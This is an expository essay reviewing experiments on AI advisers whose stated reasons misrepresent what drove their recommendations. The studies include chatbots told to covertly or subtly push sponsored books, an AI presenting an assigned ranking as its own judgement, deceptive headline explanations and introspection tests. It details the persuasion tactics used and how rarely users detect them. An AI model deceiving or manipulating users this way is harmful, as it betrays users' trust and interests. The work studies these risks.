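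The software assigned the AI one of the six rankings to defend, in rotation and regardless of what the participant preferred. The AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had instructions to present this ranking as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it also received a profile of their values and circumstances, such as their occupation, age and income, and had to connect every argument to something in their life. It might tell someone that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

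A reason rewritten to match the participant's criteria fails the counterfactual test by design as an explanation of why the AI favoured a company. If the participant had held the opposite values, the AI would have given different reasons for the same ranking.

Of the people who heard the personal arguments, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent of those who didn't, and their rankings also moved further towards the AI's. But the personal arguments made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in the AI's top-ranked option. Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

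Participants could tell that the AI was tailoring its advice. On a seven-point scale, those who heard personal arguments rated the advice as much more tailored to them (5.57 versus 3.39) and said it had influenced them more (5.20 versus 4.46). Yet both groups gave the AI similar ratings for intelligence, the soundness of its ranking, and moral trust, which covers how ethical and sincere it seemed.

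The equal ratings for sincerity suggest only that adding personal reasons didn't make people more suspicious. Both groups heard an assigned ranking presented as the AI's own, so equal ratings don't rule out suspicion in both. The researchers explained the assignment at the end but didn't measure whether anyone had guessed it. Someone can know that an adviser is appealing to their values, and even find the appeal persuasive, without suspecting that those values played no part in the adviser's choice.

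People whose first rankings were furthest from the AI's thought its ranking less sound, but they still closed about the same fraction of the gap as people who had started closer. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29). The experiment can't separate the effect of values from that of age, income and the other details, because the AI used them all together.

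### False explanations of news headlines

Other researchers have studied AI explanations that are wrong about the world, which people might expect to catch more easily. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people gave 11,780 ratings of true and false news headlines, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason. The labels and reasons were honest for some headlines and deceptive for others.

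A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, wrote the reasons, although the researchers selected the better ones.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as they are for the spread of false news. A simpler cause may be that someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only a little when the AI agrees, but can lower it a lot when the AI disagrees.

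The logic of an explanation made some difference. An explanation counted as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, so some people probably saw that the reason didn't support the conclusion. For true headlines, which the AI wrongly called false, invalid explanations were not significantly less effective than valid ones.

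When the AI gave deceptive reasons for believing false headlines, participants who rated their knowledge of the topic more highly tended to believe those headlines more. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one cause. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing false explanation may have made them feel better informed. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no better protected against these explanations.

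Expertise may not be enough to protect users from misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found in *How do I fool you?* that misleading explanations of an untrustworthy model could manipulate domain experts' trust in it.

### A bad argument and a false report of causes

Danry and colleagues imagine an AI defending the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The AI points out that two steps in making vaccines give off polluting gas. A reader who knows no chemistry can still find the flaw by comparing this reason with the headline, because an industry can give off some gas without being the leading cause of the crisis. A reader who doubts that the two steps give off gas can look that up too.

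Suppose an assistant says "I picked this one because quiet matters most to you," but its software based the choice on commission. The stated reason supports the choice, so rereading it won't reveal that the explanation is false. The user also can't check the software's records, because the assistant's owner holds them.

MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the headline study, recommends teaching people logical thinking. This might help with the vaccine claim, but it could make the line about quiet more convincing, since a trained reader would look for a gap in the reasoning and find none.

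Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives readers more to inspect. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of that reasoning affect what comes next. They took reasoning that two models had written for simple school maths problems and ran a counterfactual test on it, deleting one earlier sentence at a time. If the model then wrote something different at a later point, the deleted sentence had causally affected that later text.

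Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they read the model's reasoning up to a certain sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. Neither a technical background nor extra time on a question helped. When at least half of the participants chose the same answer, it was right only 40 percent of the time.

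One problem was about a runner named James, and the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it made the model start differently. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gave the length of each sprint, but deleting that sentence had no effect, probably because the model could still find the number in the original problem.

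Participants who chose the sentence with the number would have been reading sensibly, but they would have picked the sentence that best supported the later one, when the question was which sentence caused it. The test covered only two models and easy maths, and it was about links between sentences, so it doesn't show how well people would judge a one-line reason for choosing a flat. But these participants had far more text to work with than the flat-hunter has.

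People can sometimes tell from a report of causes that it is false. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw an explanation. To produce it, the researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to write as if that line had decided the prediction.

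Some of these explanations praised the singer's emotive delivery or the song's upbeat tempo. But participants had read that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, so an attentive reader could have worked out that the delivery had not influenced the prediction.

People who saw explanations were less likely to follow the AI and more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. It's unclear whether the slips made them cautious. By chance, this group had also taken longer and scored higher before seeing any predictions (70 percent against 63), so they may have had better reason to keep their own answers. The difference in trust is also uncertain, because only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

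An assistant would make the same kind of slip if it praised a flat's morning light when the listing had no photographs. The line about quiet contains no such slip, because the assistant had a score for quiet and could have used it. Yang and colleagues' adjusted explanations didn't contain such clues either, since the blend changed only how much each factor appeared to count.

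## Advisers that used people's values to argue for the opposite decision

A person can agree with a recommendation but reject the reason given for it, or the reverse. Yang and colleagues tested rewritten explanations, which change the reason but keep the decision. In November 2026, Park and colleagues varied both to see which kind of agreement people look for in an AI adviser.

### One value, two recommendations

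Park and colleagues introduce their three advisers with the earlier example of a parent who puts family first and is offered a promotion.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matched | Keep the family time | Being there is how you care for your children |
| Decision-matched | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer |
| Reason-matched | Take the promotion | The extra money will help you care for them |

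In the experiment, 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire and then read eight other dilemmas. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as care for close others and personal achievement. The researchers treated the option linked to a person's higher-scoring value as the one that person's values favoured.

One dilemma was whether to go to a best friend's 30th birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For participants who scored higher on care than on achievement, the fully matched adviser said to go, because a close friend should be there when it matters. The decision-matched adviser also said to go, but argued that handling many commitments builds a strong reputation. The reason-matched adviser said to stay home, because a worn-out guest can't be warm or present and the friendship needs honest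 care.

Readers could usually tell which value a reply appealed to. The researchers asked 42 other people which of the two competing values each reply stressed, and required them to be right at least 85 percent of the time. They named the intended value for 94 percent of replies, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. (The paper also gives separate figures of 92 percent for replies that argued for the expected option and 88 percent for the rest, so 94 may be slightly too high.)

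A user can know which value an argument appeals to without knowing what produced the recommendation. The reason-matched adviser told people who put care first to stay home for their friend's sake. If the same people had put achievement first, it would have told them to go to the party for their reputation's sake. Their values did determine its advice, but it always picked the option their higher-scoring value opposed, and nobody could have worked out that rule from a single reply.

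### Which adviser people would ask

After each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the reason-matched adviser 40 percent of the time, the fully matched one 31 percent and the decision-matched one 29 percent. The reason-matched adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

The comparison between the fully matched and decision-matched advisers is closest to a misreported value, because a misreport also changes the stated reason but not the decision. The gap was only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. When two advisers recommended the same thing, participants had no clear preference for the one that cited the value they ranked higher.

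They may not have seen much difference between the two. In the earlier check, readers also compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option and rated how different the reasons were, from 1 (the same) to 5 (clearly different). The average rating was 3.02, and only 24 percent of ratings were 4 or 5. Readers could name the value when asked to look for it, but they tended not to see a clear difference between reasons for the same advice.

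People can also overlook gaps in an AI's reasoning. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI judgement about a moral situation, with the AI's reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69 percent of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, but only 39 percent where it skipped an important step and 15.5 percent where it was sound. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions.

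The line about quiet is also an omission. It is harder to catch than the omissions these participants saw, because they could at least compare the reasoning with a picture and a description of the situation.

Trust in the AI also correlated strongly (0.82) with agreement with its verdict. The researchers think that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. But participants looked for errors first, so finding one could also have given them a reason to disagree.

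### How people explained their favourites

After seeing all eight dilemmas, participants in the study of advisers named their favourite adviser and explained why. Three language models sorted 95 of these explanations by theme. The most common theme, in 31 of them, was that the adviser matched the participant's own thinking, values or choices. Of those 31 participants, only nine had picked the fully matched adviser, while twelve had picked the decision-matched one and ten the reason-matched one, which is close to what random picking would produce.

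Another 18 people called their favourite adviser balanced or fair, even though GPT-5.5 wrote the replies under instructions to argue for one option and ignore the merits of the other. Eleven of them had chosen the decision-matched adviser, which recommended the option their values favoured but argued from the competing value. This may have made it seem to give weight to both values.

The other common themes were warmth, logic and thoughtfulness. None of the five most common themes was a mismatch between an adviser's reasons and its decision, so there is little sign that participants noticed or minded one. But they were asked only why they preferred an adviser, so some may have noticed a mismatch and not thought it worth mentioning.

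### Why people like to hear their own values

Research on persuasion gives good reason to expect that citing people's values will make advice more attractive. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer, Madzelan and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments on messages matched to people's goals, needs or values. Matched messages were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.20, roughly the difference between persuading 60 people in 100 and persuading 40.

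Political psychologists have studied a technique similar to the reason-matched adviser's, called moral reframing, which uses people's own values to argue for something they would normally oppose. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg (2017) showed Americans one of two messages against Donald Trump before the 2016 election. Conservatives who read that he had been disloyal to his country put their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100, compared with 75 for those who read that he treated people unfairly, a concern more typical of liberals.

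Everyone in that experiment received a message, so it can't show whether the loyalty argument persuaded conservatives or the fairness argument put them off. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, reports a political experiment with 1,101 Americans in which citing the opposing side's values reduced persuasion more than citing the audience's own side's values increased it.

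In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025), people who read arguments suited to their moral outlook moved about five points on a 200-point scale towards the position those arguments supported. A group that read no arguments moved about three points away from it. The effect is small, but each argument was only a few sentences long.

People seldom argue from the other side's values, even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive, according to earlier work cited in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026). A language model will do so whenever it is instructed to.

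Hearing one's own values may also make a person feel understood. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a personal problem with either an AI that affirmed their views or a neutral one. The affirming AI scored higher for emotional support and validation, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. In another experiment, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. Most (54.6 percent) wanted to continue with the affirming one, and they were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

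Talking about values can also make people rely on an AI less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) found that users relied less on an AI when told which values it had, although the effect varied with the user and the task. Users may suspect that an AI described as having its own values has an agenda, but feel that one citing their values is on their side.

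### Flattery or a second opinion

People may have preferred the reason-matched adviser partly because citing their values makes advice attractive whatever it recommends. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the fully matched adviser did not clearly beat the decision-matched one. Reasons may also matter less than they seem to. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people judged whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. When ChatGPT advised pushing, 70 percent agreed if it gave an argument and 77 percent if it gave none, and the study found no reliable difference between advice with and without reasons.

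Park and colleagues suggest instead that people want an adviser that shares their priorities but challenges them with an alternative. This would be sensible, because an adviser that only repeats a person's first thought adds little, and one with different priorities is easy to dismiss. There is some evidence that people use AI advice sensibly in this way. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it tended to flatter them. This is consistent with users, on average, allowing for the flattery.

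Other experiments suggest that people don't much enjoy being challenged. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people used one of four versions of an AI to discuss policies or get feedback on emails. Participants found the version that put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, including the ordinary model. Yet that version was much better at sticking to correct answers under pressure. The reason-matched adviser may have avoided this reaction because it disagreed only about what to do and never told anyone they cared about the wrong things.

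Participants may also have preferred the reason-matched adviser because they wanted the option it recommended. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking people what they would do. Since 88 percent of participants ranked concern for others above self-interest, the reason-matched adviser usually told them to take the better-paid job, charge a friend for a performance or skip the party, and presented this as the caring choice. Someone who already wanted to skip the party would have got the answer they hoped for and a flattering reason for it. Participants preferred this adviser more strongly in the four dilemmas of this type than in the other four.

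A fourth adviser that recommended the same option as the reason-matched one, but argued from the competing value, could have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers had such replies for every dilemma, but each participant saw only three of the four advisers. The sympathetic-challenge explanation fits the results better than the idea that any advice sounds good if it cites the right value, but without that comparison it is far from established. If flattering reasons explain part of the preference, an assistant that misreports a value has an advantage over one that admits to a commission.

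### Letting the adviser act

In the last part of the study, participants decided whether to use the same advisers for new tasks, such as apologizing to a friend or choosing which job applicants should advance. They could consult an adviser, let it draft a message or let it act for them, and this time they could also refuse all three. They didn't see what any adviser would say.

| Choice | Fully matched | Decision-matched | Reason-matched | No adviser |
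|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | 31% | 29% | 40% | Not offered |
| Consult on a personal message | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| Consult on a decision affecting others | 34% | 30% | 36% | 13% |
| Let it draft advice to a friend | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Let it send a personal message | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Let it decide something affecting others | 32% | 34% | 34% | 40% |

The three advisers' percentages exclude the choices in which people refused all three. The reason-matched adviser lost its lead, and no other adviser gained a reliable one. Users may welcome a challenge only while they still have the final say, which would fit the sympathetic-challenge reading. But the tasks were new and participants had to guess how each adviser would handle them, so the preference may also have faded for other reasons.

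Refusals are easier to interpret, because participants considered consulting and acting for the same six tasks. They refused every adviser 12 percent of the time for consulting and 38 percent of the time for acting. People whose questionnaires showed the clearest priorities had the firmest basis for checking a claim about their values, and they were also the most cautious about consulting and drafting. The third of participants with the largest gaps between competing values turned down 41 percent of drafts, compared with 16 percent for the third with the smallest gaps.

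All of these choices were hypothetical. The questionnaire had only about two questions for each value, so it may have ranked some people's values incorrectly. The advisers also had no hidden motive, and nobody profited from the advice. They gave reasons for an option without saying what had led them to recommend it. The study therefore measured how much people liked a reason and did not test whether they could tell if it was the real one.

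## Shopping assistants with an undisclosed sponsor

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave shopping assistants a hidden motive to favour particular products and asked users whether they had noticed any bias. Park and colleagues' advisers had no such motive. The researchers wrote the assistants' instructions, so they knew why the assistants favoured those products.

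Google extended adverts to the desktop version of its AI search summaries in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers now carry adverts, which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. The marketing company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found adverts on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries, Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*.

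Placing an advert next to an answer is different from writing the answer to sell something. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that there is little direct evidence of companies using AI assistants to shape people's preferences for profit. The experiments by Salvi and colleagues therefore show what a sponsored assistant could do, not what today's assistants are doing.

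### Five ways to offer a book

The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles and expected to receive it. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored, so on average these books suited people as well as the others did. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest asked a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. The chatbot showed five books per request, one of them sponsored.

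| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them at the top of each page | 22.4% |
| Neutral chat | Showed them first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuasive chat | Pushed them strongly without admitting it | 61.2% |
| Labelled chat | Pushed them strongly, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Subtle chat | Pushed them while trying not to arouse suspicion | 40.7% |

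Picking at random would have led to a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Switching from search to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so the chat format mattered much less than the instruction to persuade. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, and the subtle one led about 14 more.

The instructions for the persuasive and subtle chats told the models that users had consented to being deceived. A model might resist a company that made no such claim, but some evidence suggests many wouldn't. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which a gentle nudge led most of 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

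### Noticing bias and naming the book

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw all the books from their session and marked the ones the assistant had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of marked books that were sponsored, so someone who marked two books and was right about one scored 50 percent. Anyone who had reported no bias scored zero.

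| Version | Reported any bias | Average score of those who did | Average score of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chat | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The figures of 17.9 and 9.5 percent in the last column therefore combine how many people reported bias with how accurately those people named the promoted books, and are not the shares of people who noticed something. The figures are low mainly because few people reported any bias. Most of those who did report it in the persuasive and subtle chats could identify the right book.

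Some people will say yes to a question about bias whatever the assistant does. Counting the 10.7 percent who said yes in the neutral chat as false alarms gives a d′, a measure of how well people can tell two conditions apart, of about 0.48 for the persuasive chat and 0.19 for the subtle one. At those levels, someone who saw a neutral and a persuasive chat side by side would pick out the persuasive one about 63 percent of the time, and someone who saw a neutral and a subtle chat would pick out the subtle one about 55 percent of the time. For altered answers on the Argentine website, d′ was about 1.35.

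These d′ values may be slightly too low, because some of the reports counted as false alarms were probably correct. The neutral chat also favoured sponsored books by showing them first, and people who reported bias there named the right books more often than chance would predict.

The answers from the labelled chat suggest a larger problem with the question. Participants there had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw labels on those products, yet 60 percent said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Alternatively, people may not consider open promotion a form of bias. If so, some people in the unlabelled chats may also have noticed that the assistant favoured one book but not called it biased.

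Inexperience with AI is unlikely to explain the low rates. About three-quarters of participants used AI assistants at least a few times a week.

### When people learned about the sponsors

Before learning about the sponsorship, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasive chatbots had really convinced participants, since people who had only given in to pressure would have readily taken the money.

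Indifference could explain the same result. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book. People who care so little about a choice have little reason to examine the advice they get, and someone choosing a flat would probably be more careful. Participants also weren't spending their own money, so they didn't risk overpaying. ProMarket describes a separate experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

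The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, 3 points in the neutral chat and 1 point in the search version. The change in the search version could have been due to chance.

The 5-point fall is larger than it sounds, because most people had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 152 people in the persuasive chat who had kept their book, 26 (17 percent) now gave it up, compared with 10 of about 133 (8 percent) in the search version. Most people in both groups still kept their book, though the rate of giving it up may have been higher among those who had chosen a sponsored one, since the figures also include people who had resisted the sales pitch.

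This response could be sensible, because the sponsorship was random. A sponsored book could be just as good a match as any other, and learning why the chatbot had praised it didn't make it worse. Likewise, a user who discovers that the AI recommended the flat because of commission may still like it.

### Labels and warnings

The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels may still have an effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of 1. The researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the persuasive one, with newly recruited participants, which makes the comparison a little less secure.

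People in the labelled chat reacted to the final explanation as strongly as people who had seen no labels. They apparently learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the labels, perhaps how deliberately the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

Disclosure didn't protect people in an investment experiment either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds. One was better in every respect, so choosing the other was clearly a mistake, unlike choosing a sponsored book. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was no weaker when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

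*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, and 79 percent of people who had seen the disclosure remembered it when asked later. This may not conflict with the book experiment, whose results don't rule out a moderate benefit from labels.

Labels may also affect software differently from people. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes research in which AI shopping agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" but favoured items endorsed by the platform. A seller could exploit this by making a paid placement look like an endorsement. In the labelled book chats, the models occasionally did something similar by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

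If the flat-hunter read a label saying that landlords paid commission, they would have a reason to doubt the line about quiet. But they still couldn't tell whether commission had decided this particular recommendation.

### The customer's taste as a sales pitch

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers analysed 1,207 conversations from the three persuasive versions. They defined eleven sales techniques, had three AI models check every book description for each one, and counted a technique only when all three models found it. They then compared descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books within each conversation.

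One technique, which the researchers call personalization, comes close to a claim about the user's values. The assistant explicitly links a book to the user's stated preferences, reading history or tastes. One of the researchers' examples is telling someone that a book is "perfect for your taste in dark thrillers".

In the persuasive chat, the models did this 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, so at least 65 percent of the descriptions of sponsored books must have included such a link. In the subtle chat, the gap was 33 points. Results in the labelled chat were similar to those in the persuasive chat, so disclosing the sponsorship didn't stop the models from citing users' tastes.

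Many of these statements were probably true of both the user and the book. The software had searched the catalogue for books that matched the user's request, so all five were plausible choices. But a random draw determined which of the five the chatbot would promote. If the draw had picked a different book, the chatbot would probably have presented that one as the perfect match. The user's taste helped to get the book onto the list, but the chatbot singled it out because it was sponsored.

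These statements were not quite like the misreport in the flat example. "Perfect for your taste in dark thrillers" is a claim that a book fits, whereas "I picked this because you like dark thrillers" is a claim about why the assistant chose it. Many users would take the first to imply the second, but the researchers didn't test this. They also recorded whether a description cited the user's taste, but not whether it did so accurately.

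The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they believed the assistant's reasons. A participant could answer yes to the question about bias and still think the assistant had picked the book because they love thrillers, or answer no and still doubt every compliment about their taste. The experiment therefore measures how often participants detected steering, but not how often they detected false reasons.

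Fact-checking would have exposed few of the sales pitches. Descriptions of sponsored books contained provably false praise only about 3 percentage points more often than descriptions of other books. The gap was 43 points for claims that the catalogue could neither confirm nor contradict, such as that critics considered a book a must-read.

In the persuasive chat, the models also added caveats or discouragement to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Sponsored books got about 67 more words each. In the subtle chat, sponsored books still got 29 more words, despite instructions to keep descriptions similar in length. An attentive user could have noticed this without knowing anything about the books.

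Conversations with a larger gap in caveats, minimal descriptions or personalization were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. But the study didn't control when the models used each technique, so the users in those conversations may simply have been easier to persuade.

Users may be able to counter this kind of neglect by changing their request. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table makes it harder to praise one option for a paragraph and give another a single flat line. But users still wouldn't see the commission unless the assistant added it to the table.

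A sponsored assistant can also influence which preferences the user mentions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks only about a feature on which the sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully but never mentions something that matters more to them. For example, an assistant built to sell a quiet but expensive flat could ask how the user feels about noise and never ask about their budget. It could then say "I picked this because you told me you want somewhere quiet", and a user who checked the conversation would find that they had said so.

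In a synthetic test of a shopping assistant with an undisclosed sponsor, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer the questions did. The test involved no real shoppers, and it is unknown whether they would notice that a question was missing.

### Personal arguments and unchanged ratings

The book experiments can't show whether citing people's tastes caused them to choose sponsored books. The investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, published in September 2026, offers better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned who heard personal arguments. The AI had no sponsor, but it had to defend a preset ranking of three drug companies. Personal arguments made people more likely to change their own rankings.

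The AI followed the same six steps with everyone. It gave its ranking, defended its first choice, compared the first company with the second and the second with the third, restated its criteria and summed up. It could use only facts that participants already had. In the personal version, the participant's strongest value and occupation determined which criterion the AI opened with.

Personal arguments roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Among people who had started out disagreeing with it, those who heard personal arguments closed 58 percent of the gap on average, compared with 36 percent for the others. But the two groups rated the AI almost identically:

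| Rating | Without personal arguments | With personal arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Soundness of the ranking (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Likelihood of using it again (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.18 |
| Trust in its performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Moral trust (0–7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For every rating except likeability, the researchers could also rule out a difference of more than 0.4 standard deviations. They chose that limit after collecting the data, and it is fairly wide. For moral trust, it equals about 0.7 points on the 0–7 scale, so they could have missed a small loss of trust.

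People moved so far without thinking better of the AI or its ranking, possibly because all three companies were reasonable investments. A participant could find a new consideration persuasive without deciding that the AI was especially clever. Participants also knew that the AI was arguing for a position, because its ranking stayed on the screen next to their own, but they didn't know that the software had assigned that position in advance.

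The book experiments showed a similar gap between behaviour and ratings. More than twice as many people chose a sponsored book in the persuasive chats as in the neutral ones, but participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 in both and were about equally confident that their book was a good fit. Both experiments covered only a single session, and people might become suspicious of an assistant after months of disappointing purchases. In the short term, though, a company could add a hidden sponsor to its assistant without lowering its satisfaction scores.

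## What language models report about the causes of their choices

The shopping chatbots favoured certain books because researchers had instructed them to. An assistant with no sponsor, built to tell users the truth, could still misreport a value if it could not detect what drove its choice. One way to test whether language models can identify what drives their choices is to give a model priorities that nobody could guess and ask it to report them.

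### Macbeth's condo

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in versions from the summer of 2024, on the choices of 100 invented shoppers. Each shopper was choosing one kind of product. Macbeth was looking for a condo and Thor for a refrigerator. Each product had five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. Every shopper had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and a negative weight meant that the shopper wanted less of it. Both models trained on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, 50 for each shopper, but the training examples never mentioned the weights.

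The models learned to choose as the shoppers would. Weights estimated from the models' decisions about new options correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

Because the weights were random, a model couldn't report them correctly just by describing what most people want. Most people like high ceilings, for example, but Macbeth was as likely to want low ones. To check this, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the shoppers' choices, and their answers were almost unrelated to the trained models' weights. Each question also came in a new conversation, so the trained models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

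| Correlation between reported weights and weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the random weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same models after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had taught, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had taught, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

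A correlation of 0.54 is well above zero but can coexist with serious mistakes. A model could report only whether more of each attribute was better, answering +100 or −100 every time. With true weights spread evenly over the scale, its answers would have a correlation of about 0.87 with those weights if it got every direction right, and about 0.52 if it got a fifth of them wrong. The correlation also doesn't show how often a model ranked the most important attribute first, which it must do to say truthfully that quiet mattered most.

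After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers, the models reported more accurately on the other half. They also improved on 100 new shoppers whose choices they had never seen, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. This matters because commercial assistants' priorities aren't randomly generated. But common sense can help with these new shoppers, since the same idea of what Valjean would like could shape both the choice and the report. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale.

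Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models came close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose, because the people rated only how much they cared about each attribute, while the models also got credit for correctly reporting whether more of it was better. The models were also given a list of the five attributes. An assistant asked only how much it weighed quiet, affordability and commute would have no way to report the commission's influence in its answer.

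### A stored fact or a view of the process

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they doubt that it shows introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, a report must depend on something inside the model that the question doesn't give away, and it must come from a part of the model that represents the model's own processing. They think the random weights meet the first condition but don't settle whether the second is met. While learning to choose for Macbeth, a model might also have stored the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and it could retrieve that fact without observing any decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible.

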